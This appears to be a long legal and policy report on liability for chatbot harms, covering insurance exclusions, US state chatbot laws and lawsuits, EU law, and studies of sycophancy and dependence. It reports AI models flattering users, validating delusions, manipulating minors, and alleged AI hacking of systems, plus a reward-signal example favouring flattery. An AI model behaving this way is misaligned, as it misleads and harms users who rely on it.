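The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI very broadly, as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. It excludes coverage for any injury "arising out of" such a system, a phrase that courts usually interpret broadly.

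If a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a diner that a sauce contains no peanuts and she has an allergic reaction, a policy with CG 40 47 wouldn't cover the restaurant. The same policy would probably cover it if a waiter had made the mistake. With CG 40 48, the restaurant would still be covered for the allergic reaction, but not for a false claim by the chatbot that health inspectors had closed the restaurant next door.

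None of the three forms singles out emotional distress. In states where distress can count as bodily injury, CG 40 47 removes that coverage along with the rest. It has no effect on coverage for distress in stricter states, because policies there did not cover it to begin with.

The forms are optional, and it isn't clear how many insurers use them. George Lewin-Smith, a founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but his company sells a replacement for the coverage they remove. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told the trade publication Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, had seen more insurers file the forms with state regulators, which allows insurers to use them but doesn't mean they have added them to any policies. She thought some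 insurers would hold back because customers who use AI everywhere might refuse a policy that excludes it.

If an insurer hasn't added an AI exclusion, an ordinary policy may cover injuries from AI without mentioning it, which insurance lawyers call "silent" coverage. This would help the restaurant with the peanut sauce more than a developer sued over its design choices.

### Policies that pay for financial loss

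Technology companies usually also buy errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers customers' financial losses from faulty software or services. If a vendor's chatbot quoted the wrong fees to a bank's customers and the bank lost money as a result, the bank could claim against the vendor, and the vendor's E&O insurer might pay.

Errors and omissions (E&O) policies often exclude bodily injury, which general liability insurance is supposed to cover. Barnes & Thornburg note that E&O policies typically define bodily injury to include emotional distress, mental anguish and humiliation. If a developer is sued over depression, its general liability insurer can argue that depression isn't bodily injury and so isn't covered, while its E&O insurer can argue that it is bodily injury and so is excluded. Both could be right under the wording of their own policies, which would leave the developer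 without coverage from either.

| Harm | General liability | Technology E&O |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack after bad medical advice | Covered if an accident caused it | Often excluded |
| Depression without physical symptoms | Covered in some states, if accidental | Often excluded |
| Savings lost through bad tax advice | Not covered | Usually the main purpose of the policy |

Tort law gives the weakest protection to people who lose only money. Businesses can still insure against those claims fairly easily, partly because customers' contracts define and often limit what a software vendor might owe. Pure distress is harder to fit under either policy than physical injury or financial loss.

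Media liability insurance might fill some of the gap, because it covers publishers for defamation and invasion of privacy and often allows claims for mental harm. But insurers generally deny coverage if the claim isn't about publishing, and the plaintiffs suing Meta are careful not to accuse it of publishing anything. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* calls the general problem "classification risk", meaning that coverage depends less on what the technology did than on how the plaintiff describes it. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI mistakes from errors and omissions (E&O) policies. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for E&O policies and for policies that protect directors and officers.

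### What AI insurers ask developers to test

A few companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. Testudo's planned policy would cover both bodily injury and financial loss from AI output, as well as defamation, copyright infringement and leaks of private data. It would close much of the gap between the standard policies, though its description doesn't include emotional distress without bodily injury.

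Testudo's customers are businesses that use other companies' AI. When it announced the policy, it wasn't yet willing to insure companies that develop AI or customize models for sale. It also promised not to impose "invasive, time-consuming audits," so it wouldn't be checking much before it took on the risk. It offers to monitor lawsuits and report on a customer's exposure, which may help the customer choose a safer chatbot but doesn't involve testing one.

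The voice AI company ElevenLabs has an insurance policy that covers harm from its AI agents, including false statements, unauthorized actions and privacy breaches. Barnes & Thornburg explains that the policy relies on AIUC-1, a certification from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that tests whether an agent is safe, reliable and secure. An insurer can use a certificate like this to refuse risky customers or charge them more, so developers benefit from passing.

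The risks listed for the ElevenLabs policy are mainly ones that worry a business whose AI agent talks to its customers. A bank, for example, wants to know that the agent won't invent a refund or reveal an account number. It has less reason to ask whether a lonely customer will become attached to the agent's voice, and the list doesn't include dependence. Insurance could extend testing well beyond the largest developers without adding tests for dependence.

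### What leading developers have

The largest developers apparently can't buy as much insurance as they want. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a newspaper report in October that OpenAI had coverage of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One person familiar with the matter said the figure was much lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed the coverage was far less than the company might need. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the insurance broker OpenAI had used, said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that build models.

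If all of the $300 million went to the 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, it would come to about $9 million each, with nothing left for copyright claims or suits in other courts. The reports don't break the coverage down by type of harm. Nobody seems to have reported a newer figure, so OpenAI's coverage could have changed.

OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. It has also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive helps a company save for large claims in an orderly way, but the money still comes from the company and its investors. Anthropic was putting its own funds toward a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

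### Does losing insurance make developers more careful?

A developer without insurance pays for its liabilities with its own money, which should make it more careful. But it also has no insurer to demand precautions or offer lower premiums for a safer model. Whether being uninsured makes a developer more careful overall depends on how the insurer would set its premiums and on how much money the developer has.

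If a chatbot created a 10% chance each year of a $200 million judgment, the expected cost would be $20 million a year. A $3 million safeguard that halved the risk would cut that cost by $10 million.

- A rich developer without insurance would buy the safeguard, because it would expect to save $10 million.
- A fully insured developer whose premium never changes would save nothing by buying it.
- If the insurer tested the model and adjusted the premium to match the risk, the insured developer would save about $10 million and would buy it.
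- A developer with no insurance and only $20 million in assets can't lose more than $20 million. The safeguard would reduce its expected loss from $2 million to $1 million, so it would save more by doing nothing.

OpenAI seems closest to the rich, uninsured developer. If reports of its coverage are roughly right, it would pay most of a multibillion-dollar loss itself, so the new exclusions would change its incentives only a little. But the money would come from investors who are betting on rapid growth, and managers in that position may worry less about a judgment several years away than about losing customers this year.

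Small developers are a bigger concern. A company making a companion app may have few assets, and its owners can walk away from a judgment it can't pay. An insurer that priced the risk properly might charge such a company more than it could afford. That would be reasonable if its chatbot was that dangerous, but only a law or a business partner could make the company buy the insurance.

There is little evidence that insurers were making chatbots safer before they began excluding them from coverage. The standard exclusions make no exception for a well-tested model, so a developer can't keep its coverage by showing good results. Testudo's promise of easy underwriting also suggests that insurers put little pressure on developers to improve safety. AIUC-1 is a more hopeful example, but it is new and mainly concerns AI agents that businesses use. For now, the loss of insurance probably makes large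 developers slightly more careful. It also removes a possible source of oversight for small developers, though insurers mostly weren't overseeing them before.

Whether a developer has insurance could also affect how it treats different harms. Insurers have little reason to ask for tests of harms they don't cover, so even a strict insurer might ignore depression that leads to no physical injury. But a developer without insurance also pays its own lawyers, even in suits it wins, so defeating a claim for distress might cost it $2 million. That gives it some reason to prevent distress, though much less than the prospect of paying damages for a death.

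## Statutes and state lawsuits that do not require a physical injury

Judges made most of the rules that limit lawsuits over distress and lost money, and legislatures can replace those rules. Since 2025, several states have passed chatbot laws that apply even if nobody is physically injured. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. Much of what they must prove concerns the company's conduct rather than an individual user's injuries. These laws could give developers a reason to measure harms that tort law mostly doesn't cover, although many focus on suicide and children.

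### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. The text of the law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It probably covers ChatGPT, because people use ChatGPT for much more than work.

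The company offering the chatbot, which the law calls the operator, has four main duties:

- It must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- It must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol has to include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts.
- If it knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, in long conversations, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
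- It must warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The crisis referral might have helped Sewell Setzer, but the other duties would have changed little about his ten months on Character.AI. Someone who chats for two hours every evening never gets a break reminder. The duty on sexual content might not cover written role-play, which contains no images and may never directly tell a child to do anything.

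California's companion chatbot law lets anyone who "suffers injury in fact" because of a violation sue for a court order, lawyers' fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. National Law Review describes California as the first state to combine specific safety requirements for companion chatbots with a private right to sue.

SB 243 doesn't define "injury in fact". Federal courts use the phrase for a concrete harm to the person suing, which doesn't have to be physical. California's Unfair Competition Law, which Allan Brooks and the other survivors rely on, requires both an injury in fact and a loss of money or property. The legislature left the requirement of lost money or property out of SB 243, so a court could well decide that distress is enough.

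Suppose a 15-year-old uses a companion app for four hours on each of 60 evenings, never gets a reminder, and becomes anxious and withdrawn. She could claim at least $60,000 if each missing reminder is a separate violation, or at least $1,000 if the company's failure to build the feature is a single violation. The law doesn't specify which count is right. She would also have to show that the lack of reminders caused her anxiety, which is difficult because many teenagers would have dismissed the reminders and kept using the app.

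Even at the lower figure, if 10,000 teenagers could each prove an injury, the company would owe them at least $10 million, plus their lawyers' fees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue has attracted attention because it could lead to large damages claims.

SB 243 would not help the woman with the false cancer diagnosis. Her depression is probably an injury in fact, but the chatbot's mistake didn't violate any of the law's duties, because the law has no rule about accuracy, delusions or emotional dependence.

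### What a count of suicide referrals measures

Starting July 1, 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols and give one number, the count of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from the reports.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts once during the year. The first company's system detects 900 of them and flags no one else, so the company reports 900 referrals. The second company's system detects only 500, but it also sends hotline numbers to 700 people who were quoting song lyrics or writing crime fiction. The second company reports 1,200 referrals and appears more vigilant, although it missed half the people who needed help.

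A company's referral total also rises with the number of users and how distressed they are. If a chatbot made lonely people feel worse, its operator would issue more referrals. Fixing the problem would lower the count, which a reader might take as a sign that the operator had become less careful.

SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the report is limited to the referral count and the protocols, so a company can't use it to disclose how many cases its system missed. OpenAI's published estimates are more useful because they include the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent and a score for the quality of the replies.

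### New York, Washington and the laws for children

New York's companion chatbot law passed as part of the state's 2025 budget and took effect that November. An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also remind users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (but no more than once a day) and every three hours after that.

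Users can't sue under the New York law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the penalties go into a fund for suicide prevention. An earlier Assembly bill would also have required protocols for users who talked about physically or financially harming other people, but the law that passed covers only harm to the user.

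A daily penalty gives an operator good reason to have a protocol, but less reason to improve it. An operator without a protocol would owe up to about $5.5 million a year. An operator whose protocol detects 60% of suicidal users has probably made reasonable efforts, so it would save little or nothing in penalties by raising that to 90%.

Washington went further in 2026 with HB 2225, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It includes rules on suicide and self-harm and also requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. These include excessive praise meant to create attachment, imitating a romantic partner, and expressing loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave. This law addresses what Megan Garcia complained about much more closely than SB 243 does, and a developer could test for most of these techniques.

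Washington enforces its chatbot law through its Consumer Protection Act, which lets people sue only for injuries to their "business or property". A teenager who spent $200 on gifts for a chatbot that claimed to miss her could sue for the $200, but not for a year of depression or a suicide attempt. The attorney general can still seek penalties and court orders.

California has considered similar rules. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, have sexual conversations or put agreeing with the child above accuracy and safety. He worried it would end up banning minors from using these products altogether. According to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly passed another child safety bill, SB 1119, on August 31, 2026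 and returned it to the Senate. The bill would amend the duties in SB 243 and add a new chapter of rules.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's other major AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and concerns much larger disasters. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties and must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk."

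A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
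- escaping the control of the developer or user

This definition wouldn't cover 60 suicides that a chatbot contributed to in separate conversations, because they wouldn't be a single incident and encouraging a suicide isn't obviously on the list. It also wouldn't cover a chatbot that drove 60 million people into depression.

Financial harm can qualify if it is large enough, because the list includes theft by false pretenses. If the dishonest shop model in Ramakrishnan's example took $5,000 from each customer, it would have to cheat more than 200,000 of them in one incident to exceed the $1 billion threshold. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward that total.

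Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The thresholds here are lower, because a loss of control over a model counts if it causes even one death or bodily injury, though distress alone doesn't meet that test. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives victims no new right to damages.

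The high thresholds make sense for a law about catastrophes, and developers can still test for other harms. But a company with a limited safety budget has to pay for the work SB 53 requires, which doesn't include looking for common harms that affect people one at a time.

### Psychological injury in European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive comes much closer to treating physical and emotional harm alike. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A chatbot already on the market by then could come under the new rules if its developer substantially changes it after that date.

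The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It explicitly treats software as a product, while plaintiffs in California are still arguing over whether it is one. It covers death and personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health". Its introductory text explains that this means certified damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment.

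Eight months of severe depression should qualify, and so should Jacob Irwin's psychotic disorder. Neither claimant would need to have been in physical danger or to have had a special relationship with the developer. They could also recover financial losses from the illness, such as lost wages. Each country's law determines whether they could recover for the suffering itself.

People without a diagnosis would still have no claim, including the man who thinks his neighbors are spying on him but never sees a doctor. Loneliness, humiliation and ordinary grief wouldn't qualify either, because they aren't medical conditions. The directive therefore gives a developer a reason to count diagnosable illness among its users, but little reason to count milder unhappiness, however common.

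The directive also doesn't cover pure economic loss, discrimination or invasions of privacy by themselves, so the woman who missed her tax deadline would have to sue under another law. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, including some of the models people can download and run themselves.

The hardest question is whether bad advice from a chatbot is a defect in software or just information, which the directive's introductory text says is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column on treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, much as an American court had held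 about the mushroom book.

A developer could argue that a chatbot's reply is like the column. The argument is stronger for a single wrong answer than for a general tendency to agree with deluded users, which looks more like a fault in how the software works. If a court accepts that there may be a defect, the directive makes it easier to prove. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or its effect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or effect is likely. That could help someone like Irwin, who would struggle to prove causation.

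Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behavior, appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty.

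The act's introductory text gives equal status to significant harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. Hannah Madden's allegation that ChatGPT pushed her to quit her job and run up debt describes a kind of harm the act covers, but it would be harder to show that the technique was "purposefully" manipulative. The company doesn't have to intend the harm, but a model that flatters people because users rated flattery highly may not fit the wording. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that a model can learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it, which makes the ban a little more useful.

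Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators collect those fines, so a user can complain to an authority but has to seek compensation under national law. A developer worried about this ban would test whether its model steers people into decisions they later regret, which is more ambitious than counting hotline referrals.

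### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges a much wider range of harm than private plaintiffs usually do. Along with the deaths and shootings found in private suits, it lists addiction among teenagers, weaker critical thinking, wrong tax advice, and the embarrassment of lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One Florida lawyer had to stop working on his case and pay a $1,000 fine.

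Some of the state's evidence concerns chatbot behavior that might never lead to an injury anyone could sue over. The state cites a study in which researchers presented chatbots with fictional troubled teenagers. In 90% of cases, the chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without seeing anyone. The figure combines several chatbots, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT did this. A private plaintiff couldn't base a case on such a test, because no real person was injured.

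The complaint has ten counts. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, including one over collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two product liability claims, fraud, and public nuisance (a claim over harm to the community as a whole).

Florida's physical impact rule restricts negligence claims for distress, and the state's own costs look like pure economic loss, which negligence law also restricts. The consumer protection counts avoid those rules, but the act doesn't apply to claims for personal injury or death. Courts also usually measure a consumer's damages as the difference in value between what the company promised and what it delivered. A subscriber who paid $240 over a year could recover at most $240, even if he had spent that year in a psychiatric hospital.

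Florida is relying largely on penalties and court orders instead. It can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The maximum total depends on what a court counts as a violation, not on how badly anyone was hurt. The state alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If each of 20,000 children were a separate violation, the maximum would be $200 million, compared with $500,000 if the violations were 50 misleading advertisements.

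A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The second request goes far beyond what a user could expect to win in an ordinary injury claim.

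### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's attorney general are Republicans. They coordinated the suits, and Bernard and Hendrix note that they used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks they filed separately to try the cases before local juries.

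The shared accusation is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and hiding known risks. Arizona divides its case into five parts:

1. OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app store age ratings.
2. It hid its use of flattery and human-like behavior to make users dependent.
3. It designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
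4. It offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
5. It failed to secure its test environments, and concealed incidents in which its AI had hacked other systems.

The second and fourth parts are the most unusual to a tort lawyer because they cover emotional dependence and bad financial advice, for which private plaintiffs are very unlikely to recover damages.

Some states added claims of their own. Arkansas added claims for negligence, public nuisance and defective design, and another under its privacy law for children and teenagers. Montana relies partly on a rule requiring companies to get consent before using a design feature to significantly extend the time a minor spends on a service. Iowa emphasizes harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties.

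The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the states are asking OpenAI to delete data.

OpenAI's response focuses on teenagers. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. This average is weak evidence about dependence, because it would still be just under 14 minutes if 95 in 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for five minutes a day and the other five used it for three hours.

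These suits could cost OpenAI far more than private ones. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add safety measures for children to settle claims by nearly every state over teenage social media addiction. More states may sue OpenAI. A coalition of 42 states subpoenaed it in June (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). States have also sued smaller companies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's complaint against Character Technologies as a template for other states.

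### What a state has to prove

Each state has its own statute, but Florida's legal tests are fairly typical. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. To win on this count, Florida wouldn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide or delusion. It could compare OpenAI's advertising claims to parents with the company's own test results and argue that the results didn't justify the claims.

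The deception rules give a developer a reason to check its promises, but it can comply either by making the chatbot safer or, much more cheaply, by no longer calling it safe. A company that openly advertised its companion chatbot to adults as addictive might face little risk under these rules, though it would face more under the rules on unfairness.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An unfairness claim could force a company to change the product itself. But emotional harm still generally counts for less than financial or physical harm. Florida's courts give "great weight" to how the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, interprets similar language in federal law. In a 1980 policy statement, the agency wrote that substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk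 to health and safety, and that "emotional impact" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

A state could argue that depression and addiction are health risks, not just emotional impact, and it would probably be right about severe cases. It would be harder to argue this for loneliness and dependence. Financial loss is the most ordinary kind of injury in consumer law, although negligence law protects against it least. An attorney general would therefore have a reasonably strong legal basis for asking OpenAI to test its tax advice.

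### Which harms the rules cover

| Rule | Physical injury | Distress without physical injury | Lost money alone | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm | Probably, if a violation caused it | Probably, if a violation caused it | Injured users |
| New York's companion law | Suicide and self-harm | No specific duty | No | Attorney general |
| Washington HB 2225 | Suicide and self-harm | Manipulation of minors | Users can recover it after a violation | Attorney general; users who lost money or property |
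| California SB 53 | More than 50 people in one incident, or fewer after a loss of control | No | More than $1 billion in one incident | Attorney general |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes | If medically recognized | No | Injured people |
| EU AI Act ban | If significant | If significant | If significant | Regulators |
| State consumer protection law | As evidence of deception or unfairness | Easier to use for deception than unfairness | Yes | Attorneys general; consumers, mainly for money lost |

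The American chatbot statutes widen liability less than SB 243's right to sue might suggest. All three companion laws require a response to suicidal users, which is the only subject on which California will publish numbers. Washington's rules on manipulation and most of California's extra duties protect only minors. Legislators may have started with the cases they had heard about, which were mostly the deaths of teenagers. Suicide is also one of the few harms for which they could write a clear instruction, because everyone agrees that a chatbot should refer a suicidal person to a crisis service. Nobody has an equally simple rule for how a chatbot should respond to a 40-year-old who has stopped seeing friends.

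The state lawsuits are broader, but attorneys general can choose what to emphasize, and the examples in the lawsuits still tend to involve physical danger. The attorneys general could settle for age checks and crisis alerts and drop the claims about dependence and bad advice. Meta's settlement shows how that might happen, since the safety measures it agreed to were for children.

The EU directive offers the clearest new right to compensation for an adult with a serious mental illness but no physical injury. The woman with the false cancer diagnosis would have a plausible claim if she lived in Germany and the chatbot reached the market after December 9. A doctor would have to confirm her depression, and a court would have to treat the chatbot's answer as a defect rather than as bad information. The directive wouldn't help her if she had lost only her savings.

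## Flattery and dependence: harms few users can sue over

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users too much. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. Sycophancy rarely causes serious physical harm, but it may make millions of people a little more stubborn, lonelier or less inclined to make their own decisions, and hardly any of them could sue. If developers tested only for harms that lead to lawsuits, they would mostly ignore these.

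### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

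Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The main signal scores a frank reply at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while users' ratings score them at 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80%, the frank reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. Training would then push the model toward flattery, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

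The new model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Staff had discussed the risk, and the company was already researching emotional reliance but hadn't made that research part of the release process. OpenAI went ahead because users had reacted well, presumably in part to the flattery.

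The safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also checked replies about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Liability could explain those checks, but the focus on malicious users probably has more to do with security than with lawsuits.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Raine family sued OpenAI four months later, and the three survivors with delusions sued in November. Megan Garcia's suit was already pending, but against a different developer.

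Public embarrassment explains how quickly OpenAI acted better than fear of a court judgment does. The behavior also contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it."

Undoing the update was also easy, since OpenAI still had the previous version. But Allan Brooks says his conversations about pi began in May, after the rollback. If his account is right, the restored model could also encourage a delusion for weeks.

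OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's personality as reasons to stop a release. It also admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work, although many people were using ChatGPT for it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users at the time.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often models flatter people and how the flattery affects them. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in an average of 51% of the 2,000 cases chosen, although forum readers had judged the poster to be in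 the wrong in all of them.

Another set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that took an explicit position, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The typical model took an explicit position on only about 1,400 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set. That is still too many for a list that includes forgery and self-harm, and some of the other replies implicitly endorsed the action by just answering the question.

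Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effect on users. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. The table shows how the flattered group's ratings differed from the other group's, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

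| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, flattered participants rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply significantly changed these two results. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

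These experiments measured changes in people, not just in what a chatbot wrote, but the changes are easy to overstate. The live chat instructions in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues required one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one. Some of the gap probably came from the critical chatbot making people less confident, so a comparison with a neutral chatbot would presumably have shown a smaller gap.

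Nobody had judged who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, so some participants who felt surer of themselves may have been right to. Just after the conversation, the researchers asked people what they intended to do, but they did not check whether anyone later apologized. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced.

### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

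Loneliness and dependence take longer to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever its members liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

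The differences between the groups were small. With time spent held constant, people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower for emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5) and 0.03 lower for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) than people who used text. People given personal topics scored 0.03 higher for loneliness but 0.06 lower for dependence than people who chose their own. Holding time constant makes these comparisons less reliable, because the kind of chatbot people got also affected how long they used it.

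Across all the groups, loneliness and time with other people both fell very slightly. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain both results.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialized less, and had higher scores for dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socializing, 0.10 for dependence and 0.04 for compulsive use. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. Someone whose friend moved away during the trial might have become lonelier first and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

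The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Allan Brooks says he averaged more than 14 hours a day for three weeks.

### Letting a chatbot decide

Some users hand over decisions they would normally make themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic at the time. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

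Researchers looked for three ways a conversation might reduce a person's control over their life. It could distort the person's beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. In one common pattern, people asked what to write to a romantic interest, sent Claude's message word for word and came back for the next one.

The main figures are for "disempowerment potential", which is a risk and not a harm. The researchers compare it to a patient's relationship with a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and knows much more about the illness. The patient could lose control over the treatment, but with a good doctor that doesn't happen. Similarly, someone who lets Claude write a difficult email may be perfectly happy with the result.

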